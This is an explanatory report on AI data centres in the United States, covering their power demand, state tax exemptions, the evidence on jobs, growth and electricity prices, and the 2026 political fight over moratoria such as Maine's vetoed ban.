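# AI data centres as a national economic asset: power demand, state tax breaks and the evidence on growth

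## Data centres, electricity and growth: the terms and how each is measured

A data centre is a building full of computers that store and process data for users elsewhere. Companies have used them for decades to keep bank records, serve web pages and stream films. In the 2020s they began building far larger ones to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. These buildings cost so much and use so much electricity that governments have come to treat them as economic assets. Politicians and technology companies credit them with growth and jobs, and most US states waive taxes to attract them. Opponents say that other customers pay for the power lines, that states give away revenue, and that few people work in the buildings once they open. The two sides often quote figures that measure different things, such as spending and productivity.

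### What is inside, and who owns it

Servers, the computers that do the processing, use about 60 per cent of the electricity in a modern data centre, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*. Storage and networking equipment use up to about 5 per cent each. Cooling uses about 7 per cent in an efficient building and over 30 per cent in an inefficient one. Batteries and generators provide backup during power cuts and rarely run. Engineers measure the overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy the whole building uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. In Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) put the US average at 1.45 in 2024, meaning that for every unit of energy the computing equipment used, cooling and electrical losses took another 0.45. They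 put the figure at about 1.15 for buildings that house AI equipment.

Ordinary servers run on general-purpose chips. Accelerators are specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that carry out the many simultaneous calculations needed to train and run AI models. Smith and colleagues estimate that almost none of the 16.3 million servers in US data centres had accelerators in 2018, and that 4.2 million of 30.9 million did by 2024.

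Accelerators draw far more power in far less space. The IEA found in a 2026 update of its work on AI that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025. By 2027, a rack of these servers the size of a large refrigerator could have the same peak demand as 65 households. A server's load can also swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. An AI-focused data centre, one filled mainly with accelerators, therefore puts demands on its power supply that older data centres did not.

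Many ordinary companies still keep a data centre for their own use. The largest sites belong to hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft that run very large data centres for their own services. Colocation firms such as Equinix and Digital Realty rent space to other companies for their computers. Bahar and Wright (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, used an atlas of 1,242 US facilities, and these six operators account for 37 per cent of them. They report that a single hyperscale campus typically costs $500 million to $2 billion. Hyperscalers look for cheap land and power, while colocation firms look for dense networks, so the median county hosting only hyperscale sites had 36,000 private-sector jobs before they arrived, compared with 366,000 for colocation.

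### Gigawatts, terawatt-hours and the size of a connection

Gigawatts (GW) measure the rate at which a site draws power at a given moment, and terawatt-hours (TWh) measure the energy it uses over time. A site that drew one gigawatt continuously for a year would use 8.76 TWh. The average American home bought 10,791 kilowatt-hours in 2022, according to *How much electricity does an American home use?*, from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), so the site would use as much electricity as about 810,000 homes.

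Data centres use much less power than their operators request. The requested connection covers the most a site may ever need for computers, cooling and everything else, plus a margin. Operators install duplicate equipment to keep the service running if something fails, and they take machines offline for maintenance. The IEA notes that many also request more than they need at first because they fill the building with servers gradually. Smith and colleagues put average use at around 50 per cent of the connection, but warn that the evidence for this figure is thin. At that rate, a site with a one-gigawatt connection uses about 4.4 TWh a year, as much as about 400,000 homes. Their estimate that all US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024 implies an average draw of 22 GW and, at the same rate, about 44 GW of connections.

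The servers themselves add to the gap, since they spend much of their time waiting. Smith and colleagues calculate a server's average power as

average power = (power when working × utilisation) + (power when idle × (1 − utilisation)),

where utilisation is the share of the server's computing capacity in use over the year. For servers that run finished AI models they assume 20 per cent utilisation by 2030, because operators must size them for the busiest hour, and an idle draw of 20 per cent of rated power. If a working server drew its full rated power, the average would be 0.2 + (0.2 × 0.8), or 36 per cent of the rating. Servers that train models, at 80 per cent utilisation, would average 84 per cent. Two buildings with identical machines can thus use very different amounts of energy. A further trap is that "capacity" sometimes means the grid connection and sometimes only the computer load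 that the building can support.

### Prices and taxes

Power plants sell electricity in bulk at a wholesale price, which rises with demand as grid operators turn to costlier plants. Homes and businesses pay a retail rate, which, as the EIA explains, also covers transmission, delivery, taxes and fees. Much of the cost of wires doesn't depend on how much electricity they carry. Extra demand can therefore raise the wholesale price while spreading those fixed costs over more electricity, so the retail rate may rise or fall. According to *Processing Power*, a 2026 Federal Reserve working paper, existing data centres have raised US wholesale prices by 3 to 5 per cent, but that figure alone doesn't show how household bills have changed.

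A data-centre exemption is a state law that frees data centres from sales tax on servers and other equipment, and sometimes on electricity. At an illustrative rate of 6 per cent, a company that buys $1 billion of servers saves $60 million, and saves again whenever it replaces them, about every five years for AI servers. Revenue forgone is the tax the state would have collected on the same purchases without the exemption. The state is worse off by that whole amount only if the company would have built there anyway.

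### Building something and producing more per hour

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a given period. Investment is spending on long-lived things for future production, such as buildings, machines and software; it does not include buying shares. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that more hours, skills and equipment do not explain, and economists use it as a rough measure of improvements in methods. Suppose output per hour rises by 2 per cent in a year. If extra equipment accounts for 1 percentage point and better skills for 0.3, TFP has grown by 0.7 per cent.

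When a company spends $1 billion on a data centre, the work done by builders and domestic suppliers adds to GDP in the months they do it, even if nobody ever uses the building. The money it spends on foreign-made chips adds nothing to GDP. The effect on growth happens only once, because growth is the change in GDP from one year to the next. An industry that spends the same large sum every year keeps GDP higher but no longer makes it grow.

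By contrast, if an insurer's staff use AI to settle claims in half the time, the productivity gain lasts as long as they keep using the method, and it can spread to firms that have never bought a server. It may also appear in a different state or country from the data centre. A building boom can therefore raise GDP while productivity hardly changes, so strong GDP figures during a boom are poor evidence that AI has made work more efficient.

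### Why comparing places misleads

Comparing places that have a data centre with places that do not fails to show its local effect, because companies choose sites for reasons that also affect jobs and prices. In *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) list the factors in site choice as power prices, grid capacity, fibre-optic cable, land, climate, water, permits, taxes and disaster risk. A county that does well on all of these would probably have prospered without a data centre.

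Bahar and Wright found that between 2003 and 2007, before any data centre in their sample opened, private employment grew by 13.6 per cent in the counties that would later host one and by 7.8 per cent in the rest. Developers' choice of location could also bias estimates of the effect on electricity prices, in either direction, as Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) point out in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* Developers may seek out states where they expect power to stay cheap, which would make data centres appear to lower prices. Or they may favour utilities that connect new customers quickly, and if those utilities spend more to do so, data centres would appear to raise prices.

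One remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one place with the change in similar places over the same period. If jobs grow by 10 per cent in a county after a data centre opens, and by 7 per cent in similar counties without one, the method attributes the extra 3 percentage points to the data centre. *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) uses this method to study each county's first data centre. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, and the figures for 2003 to 2007 show how easily that assumption can fail.

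Estimates of job growth from data centres depend heavily on how host counties are compared with others. When Bahar and Wright ran a standard before-and-after regression against counties without data centres, hosts appeared to gain 15 per cent in private jobs. They then compared each host with a weighted average of other counties that matched its employment path before the opening, known as a synthetic control. This put the gain at 4.2 per cent after six years, and newer forms of difference-in-differences gave about 5 per cent. Even when past employment matches well, a company may have chosen a county because it foresaw growth that past figures did not show. Alvarez and colleagues criticise Yue and Zeng's design on similar grounds, because data centre openings themselves result from local advantages and expected growth.

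Another remedy is an instrumental variable, an outside factor that shifts where data centres go but has no other route to the outcome under study. Watten and colleagues used the length of interstate highway that the federal government planned in each state in 1947. Fibre-optic cable tends to follow the interstates, data centres need fibre, and nobody drawing the routes in 1947 had today's electricity prices in mind. The calculation has two steps:

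1. Predict each state's data-centre capacity from its planned highway mileage, along with its population, GDP and household electricity sales.
2. Relate household electricity rates to the predicted capacity alone, which leaves out the part of siting that reflects cheap power or quick connections.

The weak point is the assumption that highways affect electricity costs only through data centres. Highways also made cities grow, and growing cities may have different electricity costs, so the calculation holds population and GDP constant. The link between highways and data centres must also be strong enough for the estimate to be reliable. Statisticians usually look for a score above 10 on the standard test of this, and the link scored 7.9 for 2015 to 2024 and 21.6 for 2019 to 2024. The team therefore reported uncertainty ranges that remain valid when the link is weak.

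Alvarez and colleagues built their instruments by multiplying old local traits by growth abroad. One uses a county's distance from long-distance fibre routes and the growth of data-centre revenue in China. The other uses the county's 1980 share of the country's urban college graduates and growth in the rest of the world outside the United States. No single American county causes a boom in China, but counties with many graduates in 1980 had many other reasons to grow over the next forty years, so the graduate measure is open to doubt. Bahar and Wright tried something similar with the number of high-voltage substations a county already had. That measure did not cleanly pass their checks on industries that data centres should hardly affect, and they kept it only to confirm the direction of the effect.

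### From flat demand to the opposition of 2026

US electricity consumption was essentially flat from the mid-2000s to the early 2020s. EIA's *U.S. electricity consumption is rising again* (2025) attributes this to more efficient equipment and a shift from manufacturing to services, which offset population and economic growth. Data centres' electricity use still grew, from an estimated 58 TWh in 2014 to 176 TWh in 2023 (Berkeley Lab, 2025). State tax exemptions for data centres also date from the years of flat consumption. Georgia's legislature passed its exemption in 2018, and by 2026 at least 35 states offered tax incentives aimed at data centres, according to the count Bahar and Wright cite.

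Demand for AI computing surged after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The largest technology companies' capital expenditure passed $400 billion in 2025, according to the IEA, and electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50 per cent that year. Total US electricity use, which had not grown between 2018 and 2023, rose by 2.1 per cent in 2024 and 2.4 per cent in 2025. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, in *Our latest summary and graphs about US energy, electricity, and GDP*, attributes this growth to general economic activity and the switch to electric equipment as well as to data centres.

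By 2026 opposition had become organised. In March seven large technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a response to fears about household bills. The same month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a federal bill on the subject, as Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* records. About 70 per cent of Americans told Gallup they opposed having a data centre near them. Yue and Zeng cite a public database of more than 1,200 local actions since early 2024, including zoning fights and temporary bans. In the spring, Maine's lawmakers passed what would have been the first statewide moratorium on new data centres. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have stopped a $550 million project at a closed mill in Jay. She signed a separate law that bars state tax incentives for data centres.

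## The case for AI data centres as a national economic asset

The Trump administration had set out the opposite view in July 2025, when the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). On 23 July Trump signed an executive order to speed up data centre construction, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). It replaced an order on AI infrastructure that President Biden had signed six months earlier. Trump presented data centres as part of a plan to lead in technologies "essential to national security, economic prosperity, and scientific leadership".

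Officials, technology companies and state development agencies have since repeated the case many times. It consists of four claims, each of which could be true even if the others are false: AI will raise growth across the economy; a country that lacks computing capacity will depend on its rivals; construction, jobs and property tax repay the state that hosts the data centres; and large, steady customers help to pay for the electricity grid.

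### What "national asset" means

Trump's order does not contain the words "national asset", but advocates rely on the idea in three ways, and each needs different evidence.

Some people who call data centres a national asset mean that they are strategic. A government may want a steelworks on its own soil even if the plant loses money, because an enemy could otherwise cut off the supply. The same reasoning applies to computing only if a foreign supplier could withhold it and building data centres at home would remove that danger. A domestic data centre full of foreign-made chips removes only part of the danger, because the owner has to keep replacing the chips. The White House therefore paired data centres with a push to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States. It also wanted the Department of Defense to secure priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency.

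Others mean that data centres add to measured growth. They do so only if the money goes to domestic workers and suppliers and does not draw too much labour and credit away from other projects. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, modelled the effect in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), using the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy. He estimates that the building boom by itself has raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because most of the investment is imported. The stock market boom that came with it brings the total to about 0.6 per cent. Extra demand in an economy already at full employment also pushes up interest rates, which holds back house-building.

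Officials also use the idea that data centres are a national economic asset to justify public help. Trump's order told the Commerce Secretary to launch financial support for large projects. This support could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy what a project produces. A project qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, if it protects national security, or if one of four cabinet secretaries selects it. Developers may also get sites on federal land, including military bases. Federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost does not normally trigger a federal environmental review.

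Public help is justified only if the country gains something the owner cannot charge for, the project would not go ahead without help, and the gain exceeds the cost. Proof that data centres are strategic or raise GDP does not show that these conditions are met. For example, a company may build a valuable data centre without a subsidy.

### Growth across the whole economy

The Council of Economic Advisers, the president's in-house economists, makes the fullest official version of this claim in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published in January 2026. The Council compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, and considers whether AI could cause a second such split. It reasons that a rich country already has plenty of machines and buildings, so most of its growth has to come from total factor productivity, which AI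 could raise. It expects a delay because firms must first adopt the technology and then reorganise their work, and notes that much of the productivity gain of the 1990s came from investment in the 1970s and 1980s.

To show how large the gains could be, the Council gathered forecasts of how much AI will raise the level of GDP. It repeated them in April in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report. Three come from academic or central-bank researchers (Daron Acemoglu, Alonso and colleagues, and Aldasoro and colleagues), and one comes from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a university forecasting group. The rest are from Oxford Economics, McKinsey, Goldman Sachs and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC).

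| Forecast | Region | Rise in GDP | Horizon | Average extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | US | 0.9–1.6% | 10 years | 0.1–0.2 points |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | US | 1.5% | 10 years | 0.1 points |
| Oxford Economics (2024) | US | 1.8–4% | 8 years | 0.2–0.5 points |
| McKinsey (2023) | World | 2.4–4.1% | Long run | – |
| Alonso and colleagues (2022) | US | 4.7–19.5% | Long run | – |
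| Goldman Sachs (2023) | World | 7% | 10 years | 0.7 points |
| PwC (2025) | World | 1–15% | 10 years | 0.1–1.4 points |
| Aldasoro and colleagues (2024) | US | 20–45% | 10 years | 1.8–3.8 points |

The highest forecast, 45 per cent, is 50 times the lowest, 0.9 per cent. Much of the gap comes from assumptions about how much work AI will affect. Aldasoro and colleagues reach 20 to 45 per cent by assuming that AI affects every sector to some degree. Alonso and colleagues give a range that depends on whether AI mainly replaces skilled or unskilled workers. All eight assume that AI replaces human labour only in part. The Council also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who calculated in 2001 that if machines could do every human task, the economy would grow by 45 per cent a year. For comparison, it quotes an estimate that the information technology revolution raised US GDP by about 14 per cent.

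The Council calculates that AI-related investment raised GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3 per cent in the first half of 2025, and argues that this "seemingly" rules out the lowest few estimates of AI's effect on GDP. It compares the scale with that of US railway investment, which peaked at 2.6 per cent of GDP in 1854. But the 1.3 per cent counts spending on equipment and software, while the forecasts concern what people will produce with AI over a decade or more. The Council acknowledges in a footnote that its figure comes before any productivity gains. The figure is therefore consistent with forecasts of small gains from using AI.

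On employment, the Council points to Jevons' paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient engines led Britain to burn more coal. Similarly, if AI makes workers more productive, firms may hire more of them. The Council says this requires AI to raise productivity substantially, firms to pass the savings on in lower prices, and customers to buy so much more that firms need more labour overall, even though each sale requires less.

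Business groups and economists outside government also say that data centres drive economic growth. The World Economic Forum's *How data centres and AI are becoming a new engine of growth* (2025) describes strong GDP growth combined with weakening job growth as an early sign of higher productivity. Economists told CBS News, in *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026), that the political backlash against data centres threatens a critical source of American investment.

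Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, estimated on 6 November 2026 that US investment in AI could total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63 per cent of GDP a year. He also told reporters that the economy could thrive even if data-centre construction slowed, according to the *Hong Kong Economic Journal* (信報財經新聞). EconoTimes' *Hassett Says Trump Respects Communities Opposing Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that he accepts that towns may refuse data centres.

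The claim holds only if businesses outside the technology industry use AI to produce more per hour, and economists still dispute whether that has begun. The White House acknowledges the importance of use in its web summary of the Action Plan: "it is the uses of technology that create economic growth". The claim favours data centres in particular only if the gains also depend on having the buildings nearby. But an insurer in Madrid can use a model that runs in Virginia, and the Council's figures also cast some doubt on the need for proximity. The United States has about 74 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, but only 19 per cent of the traffic to ChatGPT.

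### Dependence on rivals

The Action Plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. The White House argues that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's technical standards and gain economically and militarily. The administration treats environmental permits, power plants and transmission lines as parts of the race because American generating capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid.

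Trump made the same argument in a proclamation of 4 March 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). He wrote that the country must build its AI infrastructure at home so that Americans "do not become reliant on foreign industries". By August he was using the argument against local opponents, writing in a post that China "could not be happier with this anti Data Center movement", as ABC News reported in *'Let Data Reign'* (2026).

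Industry uses the argument to ask for faster action. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2025, Levin (2025) said the United States had roughly 40 per cent of global data-centre capacity and six of the ten largest markets, and urged Congress to act before competitors closed the gap. In the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), Mike Wirth, chief executive of the oil company Chevron, also expressed support, placing AI in a line of American industrial successes from steel to energy.

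The United States is a long way from depending on anyone else's data centres. Its companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against $9 billion in China. The 74 per cent share of computing capacity is less certain than it looks, because the data behind it cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total. But no plausible correction would leave the country short, so for Americans the claim is about keeping a lead. It has more immediate force for everyone else, and governments in Europe and the Gulf now make it too:

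- **European Union.** Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told EU leaders in November 2026 that Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centres, for about €30 billion. The goal is technological sovereignty, for which von der Leyen said Europe needs at least €500 billion.
- **Saudi Arabia.** The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company, Humain, in May 2025 and promised to make it a global AI powerhouse. It has a $10 billion venture fund.
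- **United Arab Emirates.** The government is working with OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and other American companies on a group of data centres called Stargate UAE. It has also pledged $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States, with AI among the main targets.

China relies more on the state. The Council estimates China's public spending on AI at $56 billion in 2025, about six times the private investment there the year before.

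These programmes reduce dependence less than their sponsors suggest. The Emirates' data centres will depend on American partners, and the EU promised in its trade deal with Washington to buy $40 billion of American AI chips. The White House wants this, and its Action Plan aims to export the "full AI technology stack", from chips to applications, so that allies do not become dependent on China.

The best evidence that such dependence matters comes from the United States, which restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules twice in the next two years. This shows that a supplier can withhold computing power for political reasons. It is less clear how much that harms the buyer. According to Microsoft figures that the Council quotes, seven countries have models among the world's top 200, and the furthest behind, Israel, trails the United States by only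 11 months. China is one of the seven, and developers there trained almost all their models on American hardware.

### Jobs and tax for the host state

In an August 2026 post, Trump promised "far lower taxes and jobs all over the place" to communities that accept data centres. In an interview the same month, he said data centres could be "bigger than oil". A month earlier, he had told technology companies to do more of the persuading, saying "You have to convince your communities how great these things are" (Raw Story, *Trump urges communities to ignore data center complaints*, 2026).

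The industry's main evidence is PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States, 2023-2024* (2026), a study commissioned by the industry's trade association, the Data Center Coalition. It credits the industry with 1.0 million direct jobs in 2024 and 5.5 million in total. The total includes jobs at suppliers and jobs that depend on spending by industry and supplier workers. PwC puts the labour income from all 5.5 million jobs at $525 billion, and PPC Land, a trade publication, gives the industry's total contribution to GDP as $927 billion. Levin's testimony cited the previous edition's figure of $162.7 billion in federal, state and local taxes in 2023.

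Most of the growth in these numbers comes from building. Direct employment rose by only 300 jobs between 2023 and 2024. The total rose by about 781,000, of which PwC attributes 611,000 to the industry's capital spending. Those jobs would last only as long as companies kept spending at the same rate.

State agencies make a narrower case that relies more on tax. *Examining the impacts of Virginia's data center industry and site location criteria* (2022) concludes that the state's sales-tax exemption is essential to its lead in data centres. Competing states offer similar terms, and people in the industry expected many developers to rule out Virginia without the exemption. Virginia's economic development agency commissioned the report from George Mason University, Old Dominion University and Virginia Tech. It is based on 15 interviews, 3 focus groups and earlier studies, including a 2019 audit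 by the state legislature's research commission that credited the exemption with 90 per cent of Virginia's data-centre activity.

Most of the local officials the universities interviewed said they wanted data centres mainly for tax revenue, with jobs second. Data centres create few jobs for the money invested, which helps to explain why. Since 2013 companies had announced $9.6 billion of data-centre projects in Virginia that would create 2,234 jobs, or about $4.3 million of investment for each job. Data centres across the state employed about 13,000 people, although Virginia has the largest cluster in North America. PwC's million direct jobs must therefore include many people who work outside the data centres themselves.

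The tax figures are much stronger, at least for local government. An estimate for a Northern Virginia business group put the industry's contribution in 2021 at $1 billion to local governments and $174 million to the state. Loudoun County, the centre of the cluster, collected $733 million in property tax from data centres in 2024, about a third of its property-tax revenue. Companies pay tax on their buildings and computers but bring few new residents, so a county can spend much of the money on schools and roads for the people already there.

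The case for data centres has to hold for the state as well as the county. The state gives up sales tax on the servers, while counties and cities collect most of the property tax, so one can gain while the other loses. The exemption pays off for the public as a whole only if enough of the projects came because of it, the new jobs do not simply draw workers from other local employers, and the extra tax exceeds the revenue forgone. Not all governors have accepted that it pays off. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, paused new projects in 2026 to make sure developers were complying with the rules. Trump called the pause a mistake.

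### Large customers and the cost of the grid

Much of the cost of power lines and substations is fixed, so a data centre that runs day and night can pay a large share of it.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, so it charges 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. A new data centre buys 2 TWh a year at the same rate and contributes $200 million. If the lines and plants that serve it add $100 million a year to fixed costs, the utility can cut the charge for everyone to 9.2 cents. If they add $300 million, the charge rises to 10.8 cents. In this example, other customers gain only if the new lines and plants cost less than $200 million a year.

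Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March 2026, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. They promised to build, bring or buy enough generation for their own needs and to pay for every grid upgrade that serves them. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and to pay for the infrastructure even if they never use the electricity. That last promise protects other customers from paying for lines to a data centre that closes early or never fills up.

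One supporter quoted in the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) goes further and predicts that prices will fall once AI companies pay for upgrades and sell their spare power back to the grid. Vice President JD Vance told reporters in August that a company building a data centre "should be putting power back into the grid, not taking it out". A study by the energy consultancy E3, published in the same month as PwC's, also disputes the claim that data centres are directly responsible for higher household bills.

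The administration has applied the same principle to PJM, which runs the wholesale power market in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states. *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (White House, 2026) says the administration's January intervention in PJM will make technology companies pay for new power plants whether or not they use them. The White House expects the intervention to produce the largest single development of power plants in American history.

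This claim holds only if data centres pay at least the full cost of the plants and lines that serve them, for as long as those costs last. New generation must also come online as fast as demand grows, or wholesale prices will rise for everyone in the meantime. The pledge is voluntary, so customers' protection depends on the contracts that utilities and state regulators write.

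## The case that the public pays too much for too little

Critics have little trust in voluntary promises, but they disagree about what the public needs protection from. Subsidy critics object to state tax breaks. Consumer and community groups object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise and the loss of land, and many of them want construction to stop. Some economists do not object to the data centres themselves and doubt only that they add much to growth.

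### Tax breaks for rich companies

Good Jobs First, a Washington research group that tracks public subsidies to business, makes the fullest case against the exemptions. In *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control*, LeRoy and Tarczynska (2025) first point out that the industry receiving them is dominated by Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Google's owner, Alphabet, all among the world's most valuable companies. They call the subsidies "absolutely unnecessary" because demand for computing already gives these companies enough reason to build.

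Critics also object to how states wrote the exemptions. Most of the rules date from when data centres were far smaller, so almost every new project meets the minimum investment and hiring requirements. In April 2025 no state limited how much a single company could save or how much the state could lose in a year. The exemptions last for decades, and in six states they never expire.

The cost therefore depends on purchases that legislators can't foresee when they vote. Suppose a state with a 6 per cent sales tax exempts a building for 20 years, and the owner fills it with $1 billion of servers. If the owner replaces them every five years, it buys four sets and saves $240 million. If it replaces them every two years, it buys ten sets and saves $600 million. LeRoy and Tarczynska give a range of two to five years for replacement. Texas officials raised their estimate of the cost for a single year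 from about $130 million to $1 billion within 23 months.

Residents often can't find out how much tax revenue their state gives up. Of the 32 states that had data centre incentives at the time, 12 published no total. Indiana's analysts withheld the state's total because so few companies had claimed the exemption that publishing it would have revealed confidential tax details. A state exemption usually waives the city and county share of the sales tax too, and Georgia's local governments were losing $136 million a year this way. LeRoy and Tarczynska believe that a 2015 accounting standard already requires states and most local governments to publish these losses.

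Critics also argue that the public gets few permanent jobs in return. Supporters of the data centre planned for the closed mill in Jay, Maine, expect more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones, according to the Office of Governor Janet Mills in *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. The project would cost $550 million, or up to $5.5 million for each permanent job, compared with $4.3 million in Virginia. Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026), who want more data centres on better terms, agree with the critics on jobs. In *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity*, they write that the usual deal brings short-term construction work and few lasting jobs, except in dense clusters such as Northern Virginia, where builders can move from one site to the next.

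LeRoy and Tarczynska counted the tax that states waived but did not estimate how many companies would have built there without the waiver. The companies' high profits don't settle that question, because a rich company will still choose the cheaper of two similar states. Virginia's 2019 audit, by contrast, attributed most of the industry's activity in the state to the exemption.

The critics' argument is stronger for the country as a whole. If Virginia's exemption attracts a building that would otherwise have gone to Ohio, the United States has the same building and less tax revenue. Once 35 states offer similar terms, none of them gains much of an advantage, but any state that drops its exemption alone may lose projects. Goetzel and colleagues describe a secretive contest in which fear of missing out pushes officials into hasty deals. A tax break benefits the country only if it attracts a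 project that would otherwise have gone abroad or not been built.

Good Jobs First wants states to cancel the exemptions or, failing that, to cap the savings or at least pause the programmes and study them. It also wants states to publish the tax saved, the permanent jobs created and the wages paid at each building. Legislators who agreed had little success at first. Georgia's legislature voted in 2024 to pause its exemption, but Governor Brian Kemp vetoed the bill. Virginia's legislature debated 30 data-centre bills in 2025, including several to protect electricity customers, and almost all of them failed. But in July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said she would seek to repeal the state's exemption for large data centres, as Quartz (2026) reported.

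### Bills, water, noise and land

Consumer groups' first complaint is rising electricity bills. American power bills rose 40 per cent between 2021 and January 2026, and utilities asked regulators for more than $30 billion in rate increases in 2025, according to figures from the consultancy PowerLines cited in Bove's *Half of all new electricity demand in the U.S* (2026). Bove also cites an IEA estimate that data centres accounted for about half of the growth in US electricity demand in 2025. Food & Water Watch's *Sanders/AOC AI Data Center Act is Desperately Needed as Energy Bills Skyrocket* (2026) calls the industry "another unchecked Silicon Valley scheme to profit off our backs".

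The two trends do not prove that one caused the other. US electricity use was flat until 2023, so demand can hardly explain the first part of the increase in bills. Bove points out that the cost of repairing and replacing old grid equipment was climbing well before the AI boom. The critics' case is stronger for the years after 2023, and strongest for the future, when utilities may build plants and lines for data centres that never use them.

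Other objections concern the effects on neighbours. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a draft law in Memphis that lists the unusually high electricity demand of large data centres and the backup generators, substations, batteries, cooling equipment and water they may need. LeRoy and Tarczynska add noise, air quality, new high-voltage lines and the loss of farmland. Nearby residents live with these effects, while most of the people who use the computers live elsewhere. Property tax is the main compensation, and it goes to the local government whether or not the government spends it on those residents.

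The harm a data centre does depends heavily on its site and design. Some buildings cool their servers with water and others with air. The Jay project would reuse a paper mill's buildings and consume far less water than the mill did. A campus built on farmland takes that land out of farming and may need new power lines.

Polls suggest that the public accepts part of the industry's case but still opposes data centres. In a Pew survey of March 2026, summarised by Bove, Americans tended to think well of their effect on local jobs and tax revenue, but were even more likely to think badly of their environmental impact and energy use. This fits with the strong opposition that Gallup found. Polls also show that most households connect data centres with rising electricity costs, though these beliefs are not evidence of what raised their bills.

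### Attempts to stop construction

The most far-reaching proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced on 25 March 2026. It would halt the construction and expansion of AI data centres across the United States until Congress passes national safeguards. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), listed what these must ensure:

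- AI is safe and effective.
- Workers share in the economic gains, instead of the owners of technology companies taking them all.
- AI does not raise electricity or utility prices, harm communities or destroy the environment.

Only the last of these concerns the buildings. A data centre that paid for all its own power, used no water and made no noise would still have to wait for Congress to legislate on AI safety and on workers' share of the gains. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez are using data centres to slow the development of AI as a whole, so a supporter who cares only about electricity bills would be backing much more than cheaper power. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards, which Sanders's office says would stop a global race.

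Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors. It would make data centres report their financing, energy and water use, wastewater, wages and benefits (Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). In March, the Associated Press had considered the legislation unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, WRTV, 2026).

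Maine came closer with a bill that would have banned data centres larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027, as Budion (2026) reported in *Gov. Mills vetoes landmark data center ban*. It passed the House by 79 to 62 and the Senate by 21 to 13, according to The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center can proceed*. Governor Mills wrote that "a moratorium is appropriate" given what large data centres had done to the environment and electricity rates in other states. But she vetoed the bill on 24 April because it had no exemption for the data centre planned in Jay, a town whose mill supplied an estimated 22 per cent of its tax base when it closed in 2023.

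Jay is close to the best case a developer can offer. The project would take over the mill's existing 82-megawatt power agreement and pay for any grid upgrades. Melanie Sachs, the bill's sponsor, replied that the veto might protect one project but could have serious consequences for all the state's electricity customers. Seth Berry of Our Power, which helped organise nearly 6,880 letters from the public, called the concern for Jay "a pretext and a poor excuse". Emails later showed that the developer had asked local people for letters of support to give Mills "cover" for the veto, as O'Connor (2026) reported in *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills 'cover'*. The support may still have been sincere, since the town had worked on the project for two years. On 29 April the House voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, short of the 92 votes needed, according to the Maine House of Representatives'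 *Roll Call No. 828V* (2026).

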